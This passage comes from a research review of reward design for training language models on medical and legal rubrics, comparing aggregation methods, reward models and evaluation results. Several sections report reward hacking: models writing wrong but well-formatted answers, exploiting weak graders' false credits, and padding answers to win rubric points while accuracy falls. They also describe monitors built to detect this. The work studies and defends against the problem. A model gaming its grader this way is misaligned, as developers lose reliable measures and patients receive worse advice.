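Focusing on the lowest score is risky if that score is wrong. Montero and colleagues tested this on the 3-billion-parameter model by corrupting the verdicts on the rubric item that was consistently weakest in normal training. In the worst case, they reversed each verdict with a probability of one half, which made the verdicts random. They measured how much that item influenced the combined score, with 1 meaning an equal share.

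| Verdicts on the item | RVPO | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| A quarter reversed | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Half reversed | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| A quarter of passes marked as fails | 1.06 | 1.17 |

The strict minimum gave a meaningless criterion more than twice its share of influence, while RVPO gave it about a fifth more than its share. This is the best argument for a soft minimum over a strict one. HealthBench scores changed by less than 0.01 under every rule, but only one item in each rubric was unreliable, and the benchmark may not be sensitive enough to detect the damage.

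More surprisingly, RVPO gave the weakest item almost exactly an equal share when verdicts were reliable (first row), and the strict minimum gave it slightly less. A rule that directed extra effort to the model's weakest criterion would have given it more than an equal share. The standardizing step is again the likely reason, because failing an item that most answers fail barely lowers the standardized score. RVPO instead emphasizes the criterion on which each answer does worst compared with the other answers in its group.

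The errors in this test were also random, so the policy could not exploit them. Systematic errors are more dangerous. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), factual correctness and safety declined more steeply when training used weak graders.

### Changing the weights during training

A combined score can also favour wrong answers when every grader is right. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with equal weights for accuracy, correct formatting and staying within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the average reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write wrong answers that met the format and length requirements, which earn 2 points, while a correct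 answer that meets neither requirement earns 1.

The problem then compounds, because once nearly all the answers in a group are wrong, GRPO has few correct ones to reinforce. The medical equivalent would be a model that learns to write brief, polite answers before it learns to give medically correct ones.

Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP) recalculates the weight of each criterion during training. It tracks a running average for each criterion and gives more weight to one that is behind the others, varies a lot between answers, or has stopped improving. It multiplies these three signals, so a criterion gets the most weight when all three are strong, and then scales the weights to average 1.

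The first signal, $\ln(1 + e^{5d})$, can make a large difference on its own. Here $d$ is how far a criterion's average falls below the average of all the criteria. If accuracy averages 0.09 and the other two criteria each average 0.94, accuracy gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others about 0.2 each. With these weights, the short wrong answer now gets a reward of 0.4 and the long correct one 2.6.

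With GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter model, AMRP had these results, averaged over three mathematics tests:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

AMRP gained 23 points on accuracy but lost about 25 on each of the other two criteria, so its average under the original equal weights was lower, at 67 compared with 75. Yet hardly anyone would prefer the higher-scoring model, so equal weights did not reflect what the developers wanted. Doubling accuracy's weight relative to the others and keeping it fixed produced an accuracy score of only 45.9.

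Part of AMRP's gain comes from correcting a weakness of GRPO. With equal weights, accuracy was already 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO, and AMRP raised these scores to 57.2 and 57.8. AMRP also helped when models had to answer questions and cite sources. It improved general chat only slightly, because helpfulness, correctness and coherence mostly rose together in that setting. Yuan, Fan and colleagues did not test AMRP on medicine, safety or strongly conflicting criteria.

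In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), Lan, Xiong and colleagues, mostly at Amazon, trained models on medical questions using one HealthBench axis at a time, starting with completeness and accuracy and ending with communication quality. Over five runs, this beat the weighted sum at all four model sizes, for example scoring 0.788 against 0.762 with 14 billion parameters. The answers were graded by a different model from the one used for RVPO, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable.

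They attribute the gain to variance. Averaging several criteria brings the answers' rewards closer together, which they say weakens the signal. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which largely undoes this effect. The gain may have another cause, such as the order of the axes, which did affect the results. The worry for medicine is that nothing penalizes an inaccurate answer while the model trains on communication.

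AMRP and RVPO address different failures. AMRP uses averages over many answers, so it can detect that a model hardly ever gives the warning about ulcers and increase the reward for giving it. But its reward at any given moment is still a weighted sum, so good wording can make up for a dangerous dose in a particular answer. RVPO evaluates each answer separately and penalizes the dangerous dose if most of the other answers avoid it, but it does little to encourage a warning that the model almost never gives.

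The difference matters most once a model is nearly always safe. Suppose 98% of its answers are safe and 50% are accurate. AMRP's first signal would cut safety's weight from 1 to about 0.3 because safety is far ahead of accuracy, even though one answer in 50 could still harm a patient. RVPO would instead penalize the rare unsafe answer heavily, which is better for medicine in this case.

A developer could use AMRP to set each criterion's weight and a soft minimum to combine the scores, but none of these teams tried it. This would require the same few criteria for every question, such as accuracy, professionalism and safety, because AMRP can't keep a running average for an item that appears in only one rubric. It would also require a lower bound on safety's weight, because developers using AMRP can favor a criterion throughout training only by multiplying its weight, which can still shrink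 as the model becomes safer.

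## LexReward: a separate reward model for each quality of a legal answer

Legal exam questions have correct answers that a program can check, so developers of legal models have mostly rewarded the correct answer and added small bonuses for other qualities. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unilaw-R1*, trained a Chinese legal model with 7 billion parameters in this way. They fine-tuned it on about 17,000 worked solutions to multiple-choice questions, then applied GRPO with the reward

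$$R = 0.9\,R_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{legal}}$$

The accuracy and format scores are each 0 or 1. An AI grader scores legal validity as 0, 1 or 2, based on whether the reasoning applies legal rules to the facts, considers every option and cites laws properly.

With these weights, a wrong answer earns at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.9, so the sum puts accuracy first. But GRPO gives legal validity more influence than its weight suggests. Suppose four answers are correct and well formatted, but two score 2 for validity and two score 1. The rewards differ by only 0.1, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1 and −1, the same as if two answers had been right and two wrong.

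The model's average score on three Chinese legal tests rose from 46.6% to 48.0% after fine-tuning and to 50.4% after reinforcement learning. The final figure of 53.2% also depends on sampling ten solutions per question and having AI agents criticize and revise them. Training reached higher accuracy, and did so faster, with the validity reward than without it. That comparison measured only whether the model chose the right options, and Cai, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate its reasoning step by step. The grader was also a weak model, the same small one that training started from. It answered only 29.9% of the team's own exam questions correctly, although it had the standard answer to compare with when grading.

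### From lawyers' criteria to three reward models

A client's question has no options to choose from, and a correct conclusion may rest on the wrong statute. A different team, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, built a separate reward for each quality of a legal answer. Legal experts first listed what a good answer needs, then compared several models' answers with reference answers to see what went wrong. They arrived at three dimensions:

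| Dimension | Criteria | Who or what scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Legal terms, objective wording, cohesion, sentence structure, usual word combinations | A formula |
| Elements | Parties, facts, statutes, decision | An AI grader |
| Chain of reasoning | Order, completeness, correctness, no needless repetition | Rules if the task prescribes the steps, otherwise an AI grader |

Suppose a tenant asks whether his landlord can keep his deposit. The elements are the two parties, the amount and dates, the relevant article of the Civil Code and the conclusion. The reasoning score depends on whether the answer reasons from the facts and the article to the conclusion without gaps.

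Elements correspond roughly to accuracy. Style is closest to professionalism, although professionalism also includes reasoning that another lawyer can check. None of LexReward's qualities corresponds to safety, whereas PRBench's legal rubrics include a category for risk and ethical disclosure. An answer that failed to mention that the tenant's time to sue was running out would lose points only if the grader happened to count the deadline as a missing element or step.

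To train the reward models, Cai and colleagues had five open models answer each question and scored the answers separately on each dimension. They paired the best answer with a slightly worse one, good answers with middling ones, and middling answers with much worse ones. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B for each dimension on these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

Training reward models on the rubric scores helps because the scores are coarse and often tie, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of tied answers. The answers selected by the reward models were also better than those selected by rubric score. On elements, for example, they scored 66.32, compared with 60.27. This is possible because some of the grader's random errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

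### Is an answer well written if it resembles a judgment?

For style, a program compares the answer with 1,000 real Chinese judgments on five measures. They cover how often it uses each legal term and each emotive word, how many conjunctions it has, how long its sentences are, and what share of its phrases of three to six words recur in the judgments. If $d_k$ is the answer's distance from the reference judgments on measure $k$, and $s_k$ is the average distance of real judgments, the reward is

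$$R_{\text{style}} = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{d_k}{s_k}$$

Real judgments therefore score −1 on average, and a text that matched every reference figure exactly would score 0. The formula rewards a text for being more typical, even when it is already more typical than most judgments.

Sentences in the reference judgments average 64.7 Chinese characters, with a standard deviation of 45.3. If a lawyer explains the deposit to the tenant in sentences averaging 30 characters, with a standard deviation of 20, the distance is $\sqrt{34.7^2 + 25.3^2} = 42.9$. Dividing by the scale of 26.1 gives a sentence-length penalty of 1.65, compared with 1 for an average judgment, even though the tenant would probably find the shorter sentences easier to follow. The measure for legal terms heavily penalizes an answer for omitting common terms, whether or not the case calls for them, so an answer about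 a deposit could gain by mentioning inheritance.

Surface statistics like these do track some of what experts notice. In *CLASE* (Ma, Ye and Xie, 2026), two legal experts scored the style of 200 passages that GPT-4o had rewritten from Chinese judgments. A score based on 25 linguistic features, similar to LexReward's but not the same, had a correlation of 0.79 with the experts' scores. When GPT-4o-mini judged the style directly, the correlation was 0.07. However, 80% of each expert's total was for the choice of nouns, verbs and adjectives, which such features measure well, and the experts didn't score whether a client could understand the text.

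Ma and colleagues warn that using only surface features as a reward would encourage reward hacking. They had already seen models overdo legal style, with wordy or archaic phrasing that often introduced invented legal concepts. LexReward's style reward model learned from the choices of a formula that uses only surface features.

After training, the policy's style score rose from 3.08 to 8.54 out of 10. Half of this score again comes from surface features and half from GPT-4o-mini, so the result is weak evidence that a lawyer would think the writing had improved. The reward probably captures the conventions of Chinese judgments, which is useful for a model that drafts them, but it is a poor measure of whether advice to a client is professional.

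### What merging the reward models cost

Running three reward models takes about three times as much computation as running one, so Cai and colleagues also merged them using task arithmetic. Like MergeAlign, this method adds each model's task vector, the changes made by its training, to the shared starting model.

In the following table, the style column shows the percentage of pairs in which the model preferred a real judgment to an AI-written version. The other columns show the test scores of the answers the model selected from five candidates.

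| Selected by | Style | Elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.00 | 49.63 | 45.41 |
| Rubric | 79.00 | 60.27 | 47.80 |
| Separate reward models | 81.75 | 66.32 | 50.46 |
| Merged reward model | 69.75 | 65.77 | 46.84 |
| Skywork-Qwen | 78.50 | 68.04 | 50.19 |

Style lost the most points in the merged model, but reasoning lost the largest share of its margin over chance. The separate reward model for reasoning beat chance by 5.05 points and the merged model by only 1.43, a loss of 72%. The corresponding losses were 38% for style and 3% for elements. The merged model also did worse on all three dimensions than Skywork-Qwen, a general-purpose reward model of the same size that was trained on far more data. A developer who wanted a single reward model for law would have done better to use Skywork-Qwen.

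Cai and colleagues had reason to expect a better result. The cosine similarity they measured between the task vectors averaged at most 0.03, where 1 means two changes point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. When two changes are at right angles, adding one doesn't reverse any part of the other. But in a space with millions of dimensions, even random directions are almost always nearly at right angles, so a low similarity is weak evidence that merging will work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that the original paper on task arithmetic offered right angles only as a speculative explanation and never tested it.

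Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) later tested something close to it in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*. They trained a model separately on eight image-recognition tasks and let each task change only its own share of the parameters. The changes didn't overlap, so every similarity was exactly zero. The merged model kept 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, about the same as the 77.0% it kept after ordinary training. Accuracy still fell because a change in one set of parameters altered the signals that the others received, even though no task's changes had overwritten another's.

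*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) argues that addition works only if each change affects the model's output on its own task and not on the others. This condition is plausible when one task is recognizing cars and another is reading handwritten digits, but LexReward's three changes all apply to the same kind of input, a legal question and its answer.

If the merged model gives each answer one score, even a perfect merger would lose some performance, because that score would be roughly the sum of the three separate scores. A model that selects answers by this sum will sometimes pick one with better elements and worse style, which counts as a mistake in a test of style. If training for elements produced the widest range of scores, those scores would dominate the sum, which could explain why performance on elements fell so little.

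Merging does sometimes work. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, merged two policies with a similarity of 0.06 to 0.10 and could not distinguish the result from a model trained on both tasks together. But the two policies had learned easier and harder versions of the same kind of task, and a test with 168 tasks could miss a moderate difference. McClendon also describes conflicting research on whether similarity predicts success, since a low overall similarity can hide strong overlap in the few directions that matter most.

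Cai and colleagues added every change at full strength. Developers often scale the changes down and tune the scale on held-out data, which might have recovered part of the loss. Running the three models separately and combining their scores would avoid the problem but take more computation. Developers could then combine the scores using any of the usual rules, including one that sets a minimum level for one dimension.

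### Learned rewards against outcome rewards

Cai and colleagues used the three separate reward models for reinforcement learning and compared them with outcome rewards, which check the final answer against a known one, such as the correct criminal charge or amount of money. Style has no such answer, so they rewarded word overlap with a reference text. For each dimension, both kinds of training used GRPO and started from the same fine-tuned model.

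| Training | Style (out of 10) | Elements | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.78 | 53.55 |
| Fine-tuning only | 7.32 | 60.62 | 55.99 |
| Fine-tuning, then outcome reward | 8.43 | 60.86 | 55.29 |
| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 8.54 | 66.66 | 56.40 |

The learned reward clearly performed best on elements. It raised accuracy at predicting the length of a criminal sentence from 46.8% after fine-tuning to 56.7%, and accuracy on financial calculations from 81.8% to 89.8%. The outcome reward lowered accuracy on calculations to 75.8%. The learned rewards also need no reference answers to score the policy, so developers could use them on open-ended questions.

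Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to the outcome reward crediting a correct conclusion however the model reached it. Their reasoning results partly support this. With the outcome reward, the score for the final judgment rose from 36.06 to 37.64, but the score for identifying the right statutes fell from 39.40 to 37.90. The elements test is weaker evidence because it grades only final predictions, such as charges and sentences. It shows that the learned reward improved those predictions, but not that the answers described the parties and facts more completely. The learned reward raised the reasoning score by only 0.41 points over fine-tuning, which is too little to rely on without repeated training runs.

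The bigger limitation is that each column of the table describes a different set of models. Cai and colleagues trained one policy for style, another for elements and a third for reasoning, and tested each only on its own dimension, so no single model scored 8.54, 66.66 and 56.40. The policy trained for style may cite the wrong article more often than it did before training, and these results would not show it. Such a trade-off is plausible because therapy chatbots trained for empathy alone were much less safe than those trained jointly. Testing all three policies on all three dimensions would have taken little extra work. Training one policy on all three would also require a rule for combining the scores, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

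### How well do reward models judge legal answers?

The results so far compare reward models mostly on tests chosen for each dimension. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader test, with 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions that range from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Legal annotators wrote a rubric for each question, a program or an AI grader scored the answers, and law students checked which answer in each pair was better. The benchmark includes only the pairs on which the students agreed with the automatic scores.

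| Judge | All pairs | Legal writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85% | 82.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.66% | 81.85% |
| Skywork-Qwen | 78.14% | 72.58% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.69% | 70.56% |
| LegalOne-8B, a legal model | 74.68% | 54.84% |

General-purpose language models, asked to pick the better answer, did best. The best specially trained reward models reached about 78%, and training on legal tasks did not make LegalOne-8B a good judge of legal writing. These figures may be somewhat too high, because dropping the pairs on which students and automatic scores disagreed probably removed many of the hardest cases. When a second person judged a sample of the pairs, the two people agreed only 79% of the time, or 84% excluding ties.

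Huang and colleagues had ten reward models each pick the best of four answers to questions from two other legal tests. The models' ranking by the quality of the answers they picked almost matched their ranking on LegalRewardBench. But the gains were small, and even the best model only raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3.

Huang and colleagues did not test LexReward's models, but they trained a similar one, also from Qwen3-8B with the Bradley–Terry loss. After training on 39,000 legal pairs, it scored 72.95%, below the 75.69% that Qwen3-8B scored when asked to judge without this training. The same training improved an older model from 65.78% to 72.58%. Teaching Qwen3-8B to write out a judgment before choosing raised its score to 78.96%. Giving the untrained model a reference answer raised it further, to 82.26%, but did not help it judge legal writing, where a good document can take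 many forms. LexReward's gains on its own tests may therefore not carry over to a wider range of legal questions.

Reward models can also learn to prefer answers of a certain length. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) found this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, using a different test that is also called LegalRewardBench. A model must answer from a set of legal documents, or decline if they don't contain the answer. When the documents do contain it, the test compares two responses on four criteria, in strict order of priority: whether the response attempts an answer, whether the documents support it, whether it is correct, and whether it is complete. An incorrect answer that the documents seem to support therefore ranks above a correct one they don't support.

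Training on such pairs raised the accuracy of Ministral-8B, a small general model, only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and rejected answers to match the preferred ones in length, accuracy reached 81.8%. AI judges supplied the labels, so lawyers might disagree with some of them. But the effect of length is large, and the answers in LexReward's pairs also vary naturally in length. Its style formula may encourage long answers, since they can include more of the expected legal terms.

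## When the combined score rises and the medical answers get worse

Rubrics can reward length too, so a medical model trained on them might raise its score by writing more without giving better advice. In May 2026, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested for this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions, each with its own rubric, and trained a separate copy on about 20,000 science questions. Between June and October, four other papers proposed ways to detect or prevent the problems the Scale AI team found.

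### One grader for training, three for checking

In each training run, a single AI grader decided which criteria an answer met, and those decisions determined the reward. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap to run, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Only the graders differ, so if the training grader's score rises much faster than the panel's, the training grader is the cause.

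The panel also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, first with the rubric and then without it. If the same judges prefer the trained model's answers only when they have the rubric, the rubric is probably at fault.

Before training, GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts and wrongly gave credit in 10% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader, agreed on 92% and wrongly gave credit in 5%. This difference matters because reinforcement learning favors whatever answers earn undeserved credit.

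### Credit for content that isn't there

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues had the model answer 300 test questions. They picked out the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

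If the grader newly credits three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and all three panel models reject the 5-point criterion, the rate is 50%.

| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger models had the same problem. Under the weak grader, the medical rate for the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

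The rise should be interpreted with caution because the model writes a new answer each time, so some criteria gain credit by chance. The rate can also rise when real improvement slows, even if the number of false credits stays the same. Both seem to have happened here. The panel's score for the weak-grader model rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316 on HealthBench.

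The strong grader's 15–21% is harder to interpret, because the panel isn't necessarily right when the two disagree. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, the strong grader's macro F1 was 0.80, about the same as each panel model's. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 on that test, only slightly worse, but the answers came from GPT-4 models that had not been trained against it. An ordinary accuracy test can therefore greatly overstate how well a weak grader will perform in training.

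Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false credits and used AI models to sort them into three kinds. The criteria in this table resemble items in their rubrics, but the answers are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a part for the whole | 36% | Lists at least three symptoms of anemia | Fatigue and pale skin |
| Treating something implied as stated | 35% | Advises seeing a doctor before taking any action | A remark that doctors often prescribe antibiotics for this |
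| Accepting something related as exact | 29% | States that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy | A remark that pregnancy changes the blood |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore makes fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes a case of the second kind. A patient asked how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, without asking for the patient's location or giving a schedule, but the grader marked the criterion as met.

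To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion, had GPT-5.5 delete the content the criterion required, and graded them again. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the two models gave credit 93% and 95% of the time, respectively. Removing the required content made surprisingly little difference, although some deletions may have been incomplete.

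### Requiring evidence before giving credit

In Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, the grader gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. If the grader gives the stent answer 0.9 for meeting the requirement but 0 for containing a question about location, the criterion scores 0.

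MetaRubric also revises the rubric during training. It rewrites vague criteria, for example changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Like AMRP, it gives more weight to criteria the model keeps failing, but it limits the changes so that a minor criterion can't outweigh an essential one. As a further check, a small model tries to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the policy's answer.

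MetaRubric raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test about research abstracts, by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points across three models compared with plain GRPO and a fixed grader. It raised the accuracy score on HealthBench Hard by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Most of this advantage disappears against improved versions of GRPO. MetaRubric beat the best of three such versions by 0.2 to 1.8 points on PubMedQA, and the difference on HealthBench Hard ranged from −0.3 to 0.7 points. Fan and Yoon trained each version once, so gaps this small could be due to chance.

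Removing the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench Hard score of a 4-billion-parameter model by 1.2 points, and freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.2 points. Revising the rubric seems to have mattered more than checking for evidence, though the same doubt about single runs applies here.

### Knowing when to stop

Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper warning signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the policy's own probabilities. The policy writes ten answers to each question with the rubric in its instructions. It then calculates how probable those same answers would be without the rubric:

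$$\Delta = \text{average per token of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $C$ is the rubric and $y$ is an answer the model wrote after seeing the rubric. If the average log-probability of $y$ is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means the model would write much the same answer without seeing the rubric.

Answers written with the rubric are a good target because they score well from the start. The panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when it had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Some of this gain probably comes from copying, since many criteria state the facts an answer needs.

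In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps, about a fifth of a run, of the score's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end every time, so it was not useful for detecting the decline. In medical runs with three model sizes and the weak grader, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward. The gap can therefore identify a good stopping point, but stopping there improves the panel reward only slightly.

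The gap also can't detect a bad rubric, because it measures how closely the model's answers resemble answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong grader, the gap kept improving until late in training, although judges without the rubric thought the final medical model was worse than the original.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a grader to study how to detect reward hacking. Their system, CHERRL, adds 0.5 to the ordinary score of any answer that has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing or self-praise. They record the bonus separately, so they can see when the policy starts to exploit it.

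In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on HealthBench conversations, sometimes with a planted bias that gave a bonus for a feature such as self-praise. Its HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias but fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. The policy began exploiting the bonus for blessings around step 68 and the bonus for self-praise only around step 460. In general, it exploited a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers, presumably because ordinary training reinforced the feature along with those answers. By that logic, a policy could exploit a grader's bias towards disclaimers early in medical training.

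Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads the training log and compares early answers with late ones. It has access to the questions, rubrics and total scores, but not to the planted bias. Its best version detected hacking in all six runs where it occurred, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. Real graders have several subtler biases at once, which would make detection harder. The agent also raises an alarm without correcting the reward.

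### Better with the rubric, worse without it

The strong grader did not solve the second problem. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of 500 questions. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. These are its average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
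| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The judges had no rubric, but their instructions favored short answers. The judges were asked to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Many doctors would agree with this preference, but the 78.4% partly reflects it.

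The decline has also appeared with other judges, though its size evidently depends a lot on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports three training runs of Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that unbalanced rubrics are the cause. They had an AI model classify nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content, so an answer that failed every avoidance criterion would lose less than a tenth of the available score. Rubric writers can list the facts an answer should contain much more easily than every error it might contain, such as the wrong doses in Farrow and colleagues'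 tests.

After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, but its share of the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its score on the disclaimer criteria improved most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the panel's safety rating fell slightly. A developer who used the disclaimer criteria to measure safety would have recorded a large gain that the panel's ratings did not support.

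When Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same question at different points in training, answers that met more inclusion criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). This suggests that the model made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

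Training used AI-written rubrics, so they also tested the model on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and avoidance has 22.5% of the weight. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench. They link the weaker effects to HealthBench's better balance, but that can't explain the small drop, because HealthBench's rubrics weren't used in the training or in these ratings. The trained model's answers were also much shorter on these questions, at about 3,400 characters, and this may explain the small drop better.

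All of this evidence is correlational and comes from AI judges and one training run per setting. Retraining the model with more weight on avoidance would be a direct test.

### Missing criteria or the wrong sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the worse answers to the weighted sum, because points for easy extras can make up for missing the most important decision. One user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text.

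Small edits to the untrained model's answers show the incentive that the weighted sum creates. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist of 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit for an error such as delaying urgent care, whatever else the answer contains. ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so credit in one group can partly offset a failure in another.

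Suppose a group of three criteria carries 40% of the total weight, which the model earns only by meeting all three, and it meets each one independently of the others. If it meets two of them 30% of the time each, always meeting the third instead of never meeting it adds $0.4 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.036$ to the expected reward. If it meets those two 90% of the time each, the gain is 0.324. Meeting a criterion therefore adds much more reward when the model already meets the others in the group most of the time.

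In the paper, coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, and appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which were not used in training. Results for trained models are averages over three runs of Qwen3-4B.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
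| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall grade from the same checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric plus one appropriateness criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Neither shortening the answers by 42% nor changing the weights helped much, but grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 points. This is good evidence that adding the criteria scores together causes some of the decline in the medical answers.

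The rubrics may still have been incomplete. Adding a single criterion to the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, and combining that criterion with ProRubric recovered 17.1. The criterion required the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The paper leaves it out of its method because it closely matches what the test measures. But the result also fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, and the effects of the two causes seem to add together.

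A single overall grade did as well as ProRubric without any regrouping, which agrees with what Gunjal and colleagues found. Fine-tuning on highly rated example answers, with no reinforcement learning, scored much higher on appropriateness (66.3) and about the same on coverage. But it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical exam, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric left it unchanged. A developer who can get good example answers should probably try fine-tuning on them first.

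The size of the loss is also uncertain. The scores in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another. Those scores show a 28-point loss from the weighted sum, but a judge from the same family as the training grader found a loss of 8 points.

### Rewarding only what is needed and correct

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two corrections for the imbalance. One increased the weight on avoidance criteria. The other added two general criteria, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. Neither helped much. With either correction, GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the original model in over 90% of comparisons. Reweighting may fail because the existing avoidance criteria don't cover most of the errors a model makes. The added criteria may have had too little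 weight. In the ProRubric experiments, the extra criterion had between a sixth and a third of the total weight.

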